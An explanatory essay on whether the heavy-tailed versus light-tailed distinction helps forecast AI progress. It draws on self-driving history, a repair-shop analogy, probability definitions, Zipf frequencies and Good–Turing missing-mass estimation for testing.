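# Heavy-tailed and light-tailed tasks: can the distinction tell us what AI systems can do?

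## The question and its two stock examples

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) call a job heavy-tailed when individually rare situations together make up much of the work or the danger, and light-tailed when a few common situations make up nearly all of both. The standard examples are driving for heavy-tailed jobs and answering chatbot users' questions for light-tailed ones. So far, writers have mostly offered the distinction as an explanation of why AI took on some jobs quickly and others slowly. It would be more useful for forecasting. Anyone can call a job heavy-tailed after AI has struggled with it, so the harder question is whether someone could have applied the label beforehand and learned something from it.

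### Two timelines

Engineers built self-driving vehicles in the 1980s. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh built a road-following robot called Terregator in 1984 and its first NavLab vehicle in 1986, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous “Self-Driving” Vehicles*. In Germany, a group at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich put cameras and computers into a five-ton Mercedes van. The group's own history, Dyna-Vision's *Time line “Road vehicles with the sense of vision”, UniBwM*, records that in the summer of 1987 the van drove itself along more than 20 km of empty Autobahn at up to 96 km/h.

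By 1995 the scores looked close to perfect. Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a Pontiac minivan with one camera and one modest computer. The van steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2% (Crowe and Jochem, *Back to the Future*, 2015). The Munich group's car then drove itself for about 95% of a trip from Munich to Odense in Denmark. The lower figure is arguably the better result, because the German car controlled its speed as well as its steering, while the American van only steered.

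Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) reports that Pomerleau remembers expecting fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. It took 25 years for even one city to get a service open to the public. Waymo (2020), the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public in Phoenix on October 8, 2020. Earlier that year, only 5–10% of its rides had been fully driverless, and those were for a small group of customers who had signed confidentiality agreements. Waymo describes a 2015 trip through Austin as the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. That makes sense only if a car with a researcher ready to grab the wheel doesn't count, and for this comparison it probably shouldn't.

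Chatbots spread faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported an estimate from the bank UBS that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had more than 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

Many people found this order of events backwards, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months and few of them ever write well. Educating Silicon's *On the ordering of miracles* (2023) presented the same puzzle, with capable AI writers and artists arriving from nowhere while driving remained out of reach after more than 15 years of well-funded work. The claim about driving was too strong even then, because Waymo had been offering rides to the public in Phoenix for three years.

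Some of the gap comes from measuring from different starting points. The decades for driving run from the first demonstration, while the two months for ChatGPT run from its release as a finished product. Programs that hold a conversation go back to the 1960s, so counting from the first demonstration would give decades for chatbots too. Cars also cost money to build, while a new chatbot user needs only a share of a computer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this point in a 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and Karpathy agreed.

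The puzzle remains after these corrections. In 1995 a minivan could steer itself across almost all of a continent, yet for 25 years no company could offer the general public a ride without a person on hand to take over. Karpathy had a similar experience around 2014, when a friend at Waymo took him for a drive around Palo Alto that went perfectly. He concluded that the product was very close, but it took years more.

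The proposed explanation is that the missing 2% contained most of the difficulty. Ordinary driving consists of lanes, lights and other cars behaving as expected, and a system can learn that much fairly soon. The rest consists of a great many odd situations, and a driverless car has to cope with all of them. Most chatbot queries, by contrast, are on this account routine requests for things like an email, a summary or a recipe, so a system that handles those has handled most of what it will ever see.

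On the 1995 trip, low sun, shadows and freshly paved roads without lane markings forced the researchers to take the wheel. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives stranger cases in his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. At some naval air stations, a stop sign tells drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. A student may wear a T-shirt with a large stop sign on it. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a stop sign's pole, a car should stop, wait and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. Each of these is unlikely on any given day, but Koopman argues that there are so many of them that their combined risk is too large to ignore.

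### A repair shop

Suppose a bicycle repair shop takes in 1,000 bicycles a year. Each bicycle is a case. Eight hundred have one of five common problems: a flat tyre, worn brake pads, slipping gears, a broken chain or a bent wheel. Each of these problems is a case type, meaning a group of cases alike enough that a mechanic who has learned to handle one can handle the rest. The other 200 bicycles all have different problems, each of which turns up about once a year. One has a seat post rusted into the frame, and another has a French thread that no manufacturer has used for 40 years.

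The task domain is every type of case that may come in, together with how often each one does. The five common types are its head, and the 200 rare ones are its tail.

Now suppose the owner buys a repair machine that gets 99% of the ordinary jobs and half of the odd ones right. Over a year it will botch about 8 of the 800 ordinary jobs and 100 of the 200 odd ones. Its failure rate, the share of jobs it gets wrong, is 10.8%, and almost all of the failures are in the tail.

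In a shop that services a rental fleet, the bicycles are all one model and only 20 jobs in 1,000 are odd. The same machine would botch about 10 ordinary jobs and 10 odd ones there, so its failure rate would fall to 2%. It is as good as before at every kind of repair, and only the mix of work has changed. The owner of the fleet can't tell from the 98% success rate that the machine botches about half of the odd jobs.

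The arithmetic behind both shops is a weighted average:

R = Σ p(z) · r(z)

Here z is a case type, p(z) is its frequency, r(z) is the failure rate on it, and R is the overall failure rate. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026), a study of navigation in city streets, contains the same sum, with planning error in place of failure. A rare type can have a very high error and barely move the average, so the study measures how rare a situation is separately from how badly a particular model does in it.

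Suppose one of the 200 odd jobs in the first shop is a hairline crack in the front fork. A machine that always misses the crack adds a tenth of a percentage point to the failure rate, the same as one badly fitted brake pad, but the customer with the cracked fork may go over the handlebars in traffic. An average over cases can hide such a failure because the case is rare and because the average counts both mistakes equally, regardless of harm.

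It is easy to confuse the tail's share of case types with its share of jobs. In the first shop, the tail holds 200 of the 205 case types, or 98%, but only 20% of the jobs. Martin Casado and Matt Bornstein of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) use internet searches as their example in *Taming the Tail* (2020). They write that popular keywords make up less than 30% of all search terms, and that the remaining 70% get fewer than 100 searches a month each. As worded, those percentages are shares of keywords. The tail's share of a search engine's work depends on its share of searches, which could be a good deal smaller.

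The other caution is that the length of a tail depends partly on the learner, because learners group cases into types differently. A mechanic who understands threads in general may see the old French bicycle and an old Italian one as the same problem, while a beginner sees two. A system that only detects signs and people would treat the two situations with a hand on a stop sign's pole as one case type, even though they call for different behaviour.

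### Who has used the idea

The idea has no obvious founder, and people have used it for different purposes. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, applied it to common sense. In a book excerpt published by Nautilus as *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), Levesque calls a distribution long-tailed if some events are extremely rare individually but significant overall. He warns that a system built from common cases may never encounter the rare ones that matter.

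Koopman applied the idea to vehicle testing a year later. In Safe Autonomy's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a June 2018 blog post, he warned that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat any safety process that consists of driving, waiting for a failure and fixing it. His slides from that October, Koopman (2018), support the warning with a calculation that compares 100 kinds of surprise with 100,000. He offered the heavy tail as a hypothesis about the real world, and one slide has a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution". Later writers have often presented the hypothesis as fact.

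In 2020 the idea appeared in arguments about business. One was about office automation. Software may handle nine in ten of the conditions that arise in mortgage applications and still leave most applications needing a person, because most are unusual in some way. Another, by Casado and Bornstein, was about the costs of AI companies. The models of the time did well on common cases and struggled where examples were sparse, so developers kept collecting data and retraining to cover one rare case after another, which reduced profits.

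Their examples fit the standard story poorly. Casado and Bornstein say the tail would be expensive for a chatbot whose questions vary greatly from customer to customer. They also count self-driving as a long-tail problem, but a more manageable one, because the setting changes little from one user to the next and one model can serve most of them. So two years before ChatGPT, well-informed investors ranked the two jobs in roughly the opposite order. This suggests that the labels were less obvious beforehand than they look now. It does not refute the standard story, since chatbots changed a great deal in those two years and the investors had company-specific products in mind.

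The most recent use is about learning. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describe driving as mostly routine with a long tail of rare scenarios. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), they argue that this shape, combined with many situations having several right answers, makes learning from data very slow. They also describe language as having a similar tail, and open the paper with evidence from language models. If they are right that language has such a tail, the contrast between driving and chatbots cannot be that only driving has one.

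### Three claims inside one explanation

"Driving is hard for AI because it has a heavy tail" sounds like a single statement. It contains at least three, and people who accept one of them often take the others for granted:

1. The task domain has a heavy tail. Rare case types together carry much of the work or the risk.
2. AI systems do badly on the cases in that tail.
3. The job cannot be done without the tail. A system that handles only the common cases is worth little, or is too dangerous to use.

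Whether the domain has a heavy tail depends on the job, and someone could in principle check it by counting cases before building any machine. How well AI copes with rare cases also depends on which system is used and when. Next year, a better system could work out the French thread at the repair shop from general knowledge of threads, but the shop's tail would be as long as before.

Whether a machine that can't handle the tail of a job is still useful depends on how serious a failure is and on who else can take the rare cases. If a second mechanic works next door, the owner can send the unusual bicycles there and keep the machine for the 800 ordinary jobs, provided that someone can tell which bicycles are unusual. Karpathy attributes the delay in self-driving mainly to how serious a failure is, and says the gap between a demonstration and a product is widest where failures are too serious.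 A chatbot might face a tail as long as a driver's and still spread quickly, if its users can ignore a bad answer and ask again.

The consequences of an unhandled tail can also change while the tail and the machine stay the same. Koopman argues that robotaxi companies have in effect stopped trying to make the car deal with every rare case alone. When the car can't reliably determine something, such as whether a traffic light is red, it contacts a person elsewhere for help. This remote assistance serves the same purpose as the mechanic next door, but a car in traffic may not have time to wait for an answer.

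## What heavy-tailed means, and what is being distributed

In probability theory, "heavy-tailed" describes a random number, such as the cost of the next car crash or the height of the next flood. A job isn't a number, so anyone who calls a job heavy-tailed in this sense has to say what they are measuring about it. Writers on AI often leave this out.

### The standard definition

A random quantity X is heavy-tailed if

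E[exp(tX)] = ∞ for every t > 0

Here E stands for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and exp(tX) is e raised to the power tX. X is light-tailed if the average of exp(tX) is finite for at least one positive t. *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* (Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, 2013) uses this definition and notes that usage varies between fields.

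Suppose X is the damage from a crash, and the government fines the driver an amount that grows exponentially with X. The average fine is finite only if big crashes become rare faster than the fine grows. When X is light-tailed, the government can keep the average finite by choosing a small enough growth rate t. When X is heavy-tailed, the average is infinite for every positive t, because the probability of large damage falls more slowly than any exponential.

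"Heavy" is a comparison, and *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, asks what a heavy tail is heavier than. Mathematicians call a tail heavy only if it is heavier than that of every exponential distribution. The uniform distribution (in which all values within a range are equally likely), the bell curve and the exponential distribution are therefore all light-tailed, although each has a heavier tail than the one before it.

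Under an exponential distribution, the chance that X exceeds x is exp(−λx) for some rate λ. The average of exp(tX) is finite whenever t is below λ, so the distribution is light-tailed, though it lies on the boundary between light and heavy tails. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance is (m/x) to the power α, where m is the smallest possible value and α is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. For every positive t, exp(tx) eventually outgrows any power of x, so the average of exp(tX) is infinite and the Pareto is heavy-tailed.

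The log-normal distribution describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. It tends to appear when many independent factors multiply together. Its tail falls roughly like exp(−(log x)²/2σ²), where σ is the spread of the logarithm. Since (log x)² grows more slowly than x, the log-normal is heavy-tailed too.

Nair and colleagues warn that five people from different fields would probably give five different definitions of "heavy-tailed". Some people reserve the term for quantities with infinite variance, meaning that the average squared distance from the mean is infinite. Others reserve it for power laws, whose tails fall like the Pareto distribution's. The log-normal is heavy-tailed by the standard definition but not by either stricter one.

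| Distribution | Heavy-tailed by the standard definition | Infinite variance | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | no | no | no |
| Log-normal | yes | no | no |
| Pareto, tail exponent 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Pareto, tail exponent 1.5 | yes | yes | yes |

The choice of definition matters when measuring an average. In *Fat tails are weird*, a blog post sceptical of purely statistical AI, Piekniewski plots running averages of random samples. The average settles quickly for a normal distribution, much more slowly for a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5, and never for a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean.

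A mean can be hard to estimate even when the variance is finite. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, compares the guaranteed margins of error for a mean estimated from n samples. If the error may exceed the margin with probability at most δ, the margin is σ√(log(1/δ)/n) for light tails and σ/√(nδ) for heavy ones, where σ is now the standard deviation of the quantity itself. At δ = 0.001, the heavy-tailed margin is about 12 times as wide.

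### Two losses with the same average

Two machines could have the same average loss per failure, $3,000, but different loss distributions. In thousands of dollars, the first machine's loss might follow an exponential distribution with mean 3, and the second's might follow a Pareto distribution with minimum m = 1 and tail exponent α = 1.5. The mean of this Pareto distribution is αm/(α − 1) = 1.5/0.5 = 3.

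| Chance that a loss exceeds | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 37% | 19% |
| $10,000 | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| $30,000 | 0.0045% | 0.6% |
| $100,000 | about 3 in a million billion | 0.1% |

For modest losses, the Pareto machine looks safer. Its median loss is about $1,600, against $2,100 for the other machine, and it is less likely to cause a loss above the average. The two machines are almost equally likely to cause a loss above $10,000. But the Pareto machine is over 130 times as likely to cause a loss above $30,000, with a probability of about 0.006 against 0.000045.

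An owner who had recorded 100 failures of each machine might not notice the difference, because it lies mostly in large losses that the owner probably hasn't seen yet. The chance that none of the Pareto machine's 100 losses exceeded $30,000 is about 54%.

The difference also persists at larger losses. If an exponential loss has already passed $30,000, the chance that it also passes $60,000 is again only 0.000045. For the Pareto, the chance is 35%, and it is the same for a loss that has passed $1 million to also pass $2 million. Even a very large Pareto loss therefore gives little reason to rule out a much larger one.

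Heavy tails also change how a bad year comes about. Wierman illustrates this with a poll of 50 students. If their total height is unusually large, many of them are probably a bit tall, but if their Instagram followers total just over a million, one student is probably a celebrity. For practically all the heavy-tailed distributions that people use, an extremely large sum usually comes almost entirely from one term, which Foss and colleagues call the principle of a single big jump. An extremely bad year would therefore come from many above-average losses for the exponential machine and from a single huge loss for the Pareto machine.

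### Frequency, loss and difficulty

The machines' losses are numbers in dollars, so the definition applies to them directly. It is less clear what writers are counting when they call driving heavy-tailed. Levesque's definition in Nautilus, which covers events that are individually rare but significant overall, is mainly about frequency. Mobileye's *Driving the Long Tail* combines frequency with harm, describing a huge collection of scenarios, each with a tiny probability, that together dominate the safety risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the tail of driving as the truly challenging cases, which introduces difficulty as well.

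Frequency, loss and difficulty all affect the harm that a system does, and an extension of the repair shop's weighted average shows how:

average loss per case = Σ p(z) · r(z) · L(z)

As before, p(z) is the frequency of case type z and r(z) is the system's failure rate on it. L(z) is the average loss when the system fails on that type. A rare type can account for most of the total loss if L(z) is large enough, and a frequent type can add almost nothing if the system rarely fails on it.

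In the bicycle repair shop, the machine botched about 108 jobs a year. Suppose one of them is the missed crack in the front fork, which costs the shop $50,000 in damages, while each of the other 107 costs $20 to put right. The year's losses come to $52,140, and the fork accounts for 96% of them. If the owner starts X-raying every fork before the machine touches the bicycle, the losses fall to $2,140. This removes the tail of losses without changing the tail of case types, because the shop still gets the same mix of repairs.

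The three quantities can also come apart between jobs. Here are three invented ones, with "heavy" and "light" in the loose sense:

| Job | Frequency of case types | Loss from a failure | Difficulty of a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up stamps in a catalogue | Heavy: thousands of designs, most of which turn up once | Light: a stamp goes on the wrong page | Light: the same simple search works for every stamp |
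| Watching a warehouse for smoke | Light: clear air, smoke or a broken sensor | Heavy: most missed fires burn a bin, but a few burn the street | Light: smoke is easy to detect |
| Drawing up school timetables | Light: always the same kind of problem | Light: the school keeps last year's timetable | Heavy: most take an hour, but a few take weeks |

A company deciding whether to automate these jobs would face a different problem in each. The stamp machine needs a method that covers unfamiliar designs, the smoke detector needs to do one simple thing extremely reliably, and the timetable program needs a sensible way to give up.

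Difficulty is the most awkward of the three to measure. A failure rate can't exceed 1, so its distribution can't be heavy-tailed in the formal sense. Hours of work could be heavy-tailed, and so could the number of examples a system needs before it can handle a case. Both measures depend on who or what is doing the work; the stamps, for example, would be very hard for someone without a catalogue.

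People who call driving heavy-tailed usually mean that the rare situations are also the hard and dangerous ones. That may well be true, but it is a further claim that needs its own evidence, because a rare situation can also be easy and safe to handle. For example, a driver may meet a procession of vintage tractors only once in a lifetime, but only has to slow down.

### Case types have no natural order

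The standard definition concerns what happens as x gets larger, so it requires values that can be ordered. Losses have a natural order, since $60,000 is more than $30,000. Case types, such as a rusted seat post or a French thread, have no natural order, so none is further out in the tail than another until someone ranks them.

Case types are usually ranked by frequency, with the most common first. A domain has a long tail of case types if those far down the list still add up to a substantial share of cases. The standard model is the Zipf distribution, in which the r-th most common type has a frequency proportional to r to the power −β. The share of cases that belong to rare types depends heavily on β. In a domain with 100,000 types, the types outside the 100 most common make up 57% of all cases if β is 1, about 7% if β is 1.5, and 0.6% if β is 2. Frequencies follow a power law for all three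 values of β, but a system that handled only the 100 most common types would fail on most cases if β is 1 and on almost none if β is 2.

We can also get a number from case types by picking a type at random and counting how often it occurs. Statisticians often do this with words. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) counts the words in the novel *Moby Dick*. It has 18,855 distinct words, which appear about 11 times each on average, while the most common one appears 14,086 times and makes up nearly 7% of the text. The heavy tail of these counts is made up of the most common words, whereas people who build self-driving cars worry about the rare cases.

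The word counts in *Moby Dick* are a famous example of a power law, but Clauset and colleagues fit their curve only to words that appear about seven times or more. That leaves out nearly 16,000 of the 18,855 distinct words, all of them rare. The fit is therefore good evidence about the relative frequencies of common words, but much weaker evidence that rare words follow a power law.

Ranked frequencies also depend on how finely someone divides the same cases into types. In the repair shop, 800 of 1,000 jobs belonged to five common types. If the mechanic split flat tyres by brand of tyre, position of the hole and cause of the puncture, one common type would become dozens of uncommon ones. If the mechanic recorded every scratch, each of the 1,000 bicycles would be unique and every job would be in the tail. Filing every job under "broken bicycle" would remove the tail entirely.

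Grouping cases by whether learning one helps with the rest keeps this from being arbitrary, but the answer then depends on the learner, as it did with the French and Italian threads. Losses don't have this problem, because the amount of a $50,000 claim is the same however the shop files the repair.

### Objections to a yes-or-no label

Under the formal definition, even a loss is light-tailed if it has an upper limit. If X can never exceed B, then exp(tX) can never exceed exp(tB), so its average is finite. Equivalently, as Foss and colleagues state, a heavy-tailed quantity must have some chance of exceeding any finite value. No accident can destroy more than everything that exists, so on a strict reading every real loss is light-tailed. The same is true of ranks in any domain with a finite number of case types.

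This objection is correct, but it matters less than it seems to. Suppose the law limits the Pareto machine's losses to $1 billion per failure. The losses are then formally light-tailed, but the average falls only from $3,000 to about $2,998, and the chance of a loss above $30,000 doesn't change. An owner would have no reason to treat the machine differently. *What's Hard About Long Tails* takes a similar view of an insurer whose losses bankruptcy law would limit in practice.

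A limit does matter if it is low enough to fall within the range of losses that the owner cares about. If the machine's maker could never lose more than $10,000 on a failure, someone else would bear the largest losses in the Pareto tail. The formal definition does not account for which losses the owner cares about.

The other objection is that data alone can't establish whether a distribution is heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailedness is a property of the limit as x goes to infinity, and every data set has a largest value. Two distributions can agree over the whole observed range and differ beyond it.

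Clauset and colleagues show how hard it is to identify a power law from a small sample. Their test finds the power law that best fits the data and measures the largest gap between the fitted distribution and the data. It then generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and checks how often they fit worse than the real data do. They reject the power law if the artificial data fit worse 10% of the time or less. When they tried the test on samples of 100 values drawn from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, it typically failed to reject the power law for any of them.

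They then tested 24 real data sets that people had thought might follow power laws, including earthquakes, city populations and deaths in wars. Seventeen were consistent with a power law, but the evidence for one was convincing only for the word counts from *Moby Dick*, because alternative distributions explained the other data sets about as well or better. The log-normal was especially hard to exclude, and Clauset and colleagues could rule it out for only one data set, the sizes of files that people downloaded from the web.

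Their results support the broad idea of a heavy tail more than they support power laws. They could reject the exponential for all but three of the 24 data sets, so most of these quantities have more large values than an exponential would produce, at least over the observed range. But for nine data sets, including earthquakes and telephone calls, a power law with an exponential cut-off fitted clearly better than a pure one. Such a curve looks like a power law over a long range and then drops exponentially, which makes it light-tailed by the standard definition. A researcher could therefore fit very unequal data well and still classify them as light-tailed.

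Clauset and colleagues warn that curves which are indistinguishable over the observed data can give enormously different predictions for large, rare events. Those events matter most to anyone asking whether a machine is safe.

### How heavy instead of whether

These problems led to a dispute over the label "heavy-tailed" on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good effectively. The discussion was about how much people differ in what they achieve at work, so its figures can't be applied to driving or chatbots, but the same dispute could arise over any quantity.

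Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people*, compared the share of output that came from the top 1% of people. In simpler jobs such as cook and mail carrier, where researchers had reported bell curves, the share was 3–3.7%. In fields where researchers had reported heavy tails, such as scientific citations and start-up valuations, it ranged from 4% to over 80%. These fields differed from one another far more than the lightest-tailed of them differed from cooking.

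A commenter with a background in finance would have preferred to drop the word "heavy-tailed" altogether. The commenter simulated several log-normal distributions, which are all formally heavy-tailed, and found that the top 1% held between 1.02% and 9.5% of the total. In an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, the top 1% holds about 5.6%. So a heavy-tailed distribution can be less concentrated than a light-tailed one. The commenter objected that people reason from "many factors multiply" to "log-normal" to "heavy-tailed" to "the top 1% must matter enormously", when the last step doesn't follow.

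Max Daniel largely agreed. Daniel wrote that, for real work, the question of whether a distribution fits the formal definition is "closer to ill-posed or meaningless than true or false". Daniel thought it better to ask how large a share the top 1% holds, or whatever other share matters for the decision.

Daniel did defend the vocabulary of limits. Calling growth exponential is useful even though an exponential curve can look straight over a short stretch. Computer scientists sort algorithms by how their running time grows as inputs become arbitrarily large, though nobody runs them on such inputs. The commenter replied that those terms weren't leading people to bad conclusions, while "heavy-tailed" was. Both have a point, because a term about limits is harmless among people who routinely check whether the limit is relevant, but writers who apply "heavy-tailed" to jobs seldom check this.

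The distinction between heavy and light tails can guide decisions even if it is a matter of degree. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), a summary by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends that employers spend a lot on advertising and selection where output is heavy-tailed and partly predictable. Choosing the best candidate matters less where tails are thinner. An employer can follow this advice without deciding where light stops and heavy begins. Similarly, Clauset and colleagues say that engineers planning for overloads on a computer network may only need to measure how heavy a tail is, not whether it follows a power law.

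Heavy tails sometimes call for a different kind of decision. Wierman gives the example of a queue of jobs for a computer, where the aim is to make very long delays as rare as possible. If job lengths are light-tailed, the best policy is to serve jobs in the order they arrive, but if they are heavy-tailed, it is best to serve whichever job has the least work left, because one very long job at the front would hold up all the jobs behind it. This is a good argument for keeping the distinction in theory, though the computer's owner still has to judge which policy suits the job lengths that actually occur.

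People can still make decisions when they are uncertain about the tail. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 90% chance that a machine's losses follow the exponential distribution from the earlier comparison and a 10% chance that they follow the Pareto. The overall chance of a loss above $30,000 is then about 0.00065, which is 14 times the exponential figure and about a ninth of the Pareto one. Daniel and Todd advise more generally that even a modest suspicion of a heavy tail should move people part of the way towards acting as if there were one.

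For a job someone wants to give an AI system, Daniel's question splits into at least two. One is what share of cases falls outside the most common types, given a stated way of grouping them. The other is what share of the total loss comes from the worst 1% of failures. In the repair shop, 20% of jobs fall outside the five common types, and the worst 1% of failures, a single botched job, causes 96% of the loss. These numbers are more informative than calling the shop heavy-tailed, and they show which tail accounts for most of the loss.

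They can also mislead. Daniel and Todd advise choosing the population with care, since the wealth of all citizens and the wealth of billionaires give very different shares. Chance also affects the result. In a year when no bicycle with a cracked fork came in, the shop's records would show 107 mistakes at $20 each, and the worst 1% of failures would account for about 1% of the loss. From those records, the owner would badly underestimate how heavy the tail was.

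## Why rare cases escape testing and repair

Engineers usually make a system safer by testing it, fixing whatever goes wrong and testing again. If the failures come from a long tail, engineers can do this for a very long time and still have a system almost as dangerous as the one they started with.

### Two cars that fail equally often

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) imagines two self-driving cars that each meet one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first car faces 100 types of surprise, each of which comes up once per 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 types, each of which comes up once per 100 billion miles. Someone who only counted failures couldn't tell the cars apart.

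Suppose each car drives a billion test miles, which Koopman puts at about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Each car will meet about 1,000 surprises, and the short-list car will meet each type about ten times. The chance that it misses any given type is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so its engineers will almost certainly see every type. If all their fixes work, they will have removed practically all the danger.

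Nearly all of the long-list car's 1,000 surprises will be different, so they will cover about 995 types, or 1% of the list. Fixing them raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The engineers would need about 460 billion test miles to raise that average to 100 million miles, compared with 460 million test miles for the short-list car.

Koopman made these numbers up, so they aren't evidence about real test mileage. But engineers could measure a difference between the two cars during the test, even if they didn't know how long either list was.

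### Estimating the chance of something new

The missing mass is the probability that the next case will be of a type that hasn't come up yet. In Koopman's example, where the cases are surprises, the missing mass after a billion miles is 99% for the long-list car and about 0.005% for the short-list car. If every fix works, the remaining rate of surprises is the original rate multiplied by the missing mass.

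Engineers can't calculate the missing mass directly, because they don't know the frequencies of types they have never met. They can estimate it from their records with the Good–Turing formula:

estimated missing mass = (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

According to *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011), Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. People have since used the same reasoning for animal species and words in a language.

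Records of known types contain information about unknown ones. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) mentions one explanation. If we remove one observation from the records and its type appears nowhere else, that observation would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. Repeating this for every observation gives the share that would have been new, which is the share whose type appears only once.

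The same result follows from algebra. A type with frequency p appears exactly once in n observations with probability n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and summing over all types gives Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1). This is the average missing mass after n − 1 observations, since each term is the probability that a type is absent from the first n − 1 observations and appears in the next.

The long-list car's records would show about 990 types once and five types twice, so its estimate would be 990/1,000, or 0.99. The short-list car's records would probably show no type only once, so its estimate would be 0. The engineers could tell the cars apart well before a billion miles. After 30 surprises, or about 30 million miles, the short-list car has a 99% chance of having encountered some type twice, compared with 0.4% for the long-list car.

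For the estimate to work, the engineers have to record a situation each time it comes up, even after the car can handle it. If a company fixes each type of surprise the first time it appears and logs only failures, no type will appear in the log twice, and the formula will give 100% for either car.

The formula also treats observations as independent. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) notes that this may be unrealistic for data such as words in a sentence. Driving data has the same problem. If a car meets six flooded streets in one afternoon, it records flooding as a repeated type, which makes the list of types look more complete than it is.

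The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide cases into types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) propose a version of it in *Blind-Spot Mass* for checking whether a system's data cover the situations it will meet in use. Their measure is the total probability of situations with fewer than a minimum number of examples, which makes sense if one example isn't enough to learn from. They tried it on 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The total probability of types with too few examples rose as the types became finer.

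With an even finer division, about 95% of the probability was in types with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found roughly the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they take the match as a sign that the measure works across fields. A simpler explanation is that a small sample divided very finely has few types with five or more examples. Pal and colleagues also computed these figures from observed frequencies, which give every unseen type a probability of zero. The 95% therefore measures how thinly the recorded cases are spread across types, and it leaves out the unseen types, whose probability Good–Turing is meant to estimate.

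Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no method can reliably estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. The Good–Turing estimator is this accurate when frequencies follow a power law, because the number of types seen exactly once keeps growing and chance variations in it matter less. It fails when frequencies fall geometrically, with each type a fixed fraction as common as the one before, because only a handful of types have been seen exactly once at any time, and one more or one fewer changes the estimate a lot.

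This makes a long tail easier to detect than to rule out. The estimate of 0.99 for the long-list car is accurate. The estimate of 0 for the short-list car is close to the truth in absolute terms, but the smallest estimate above zero from 1,000 observations is 1 in 1,000, so they can't be used to tell whether the real figure is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. That difference may matter to someone who has to certify the car.

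Even a rough estimate gives testers a better reason to stop than having no known bugs left. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes that security assessors use Good–Turing to estimate the chance that an attacker will find a weakness they missed. For self-driving cars, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) links the decision to stop testing to how much remaining risk the assessors will accept. Like the failure rate, though, the missing mass doesn't account for harm, and nobody can estimate the harm from a type that nobody has thought of.

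### How quickly more testing helps

Koopman's cars are unusual because all their types of surprise are equally common. The long-list car therefore has trouble because its list is long, not because it has a tail of rarer types. With m equally common types, the missing mass after T observations is about e^(−T/m), so each halving takes another 0.69m observations. That means 69 more surprises for the short-list car and 69,000 more for the long-list car.

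Most real lists are uneven. Suppose the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, with p(r) = c·r^(−β) at rank r, where β is greater than 1 so that the frequencies of an endless list have a finite sum. We can derive the missing mass after T observations in three steps.

1. Types with a frequency well above 1/T have almost certainly appeared, and types with a frequency well below it probably haven't. The boundary is the rank R at which c·R^(−β) = 1/T, so R = (cT)^(1/β).
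2. The missing mass is roughly the total frequency of the types beyond R, which is about c·R^(1−β)/(β − 1).
3. Putting the value of R into that expression gives a missing mass proportional to T^(−(β−1)/β).

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derives the same power more carefully. In his model, a learner memorises the right answer for each type and makes a mistake only when a type is new, so its error rate equals the missing mass. He shows that the missing mass falls roughly as 1/T if frequencies fall geometrically.

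Halving the missing mass therefore takes 2^(β/(β−1)) times as much data under a Zipf distribution. This number grows very quickly as β approaches 1:

| Frequencies of the types | Missing mass after 1,000 observations | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, each type half as common as the last | 0.14% | 2 times | 10 times |
| Zipf, β = 2 | 2.2% | 4 times | 100 times |
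| Zipf, β = 1.5 | 9.4% | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Zipf, β = 1.25 | 27% | 32 times | 100,000 times |

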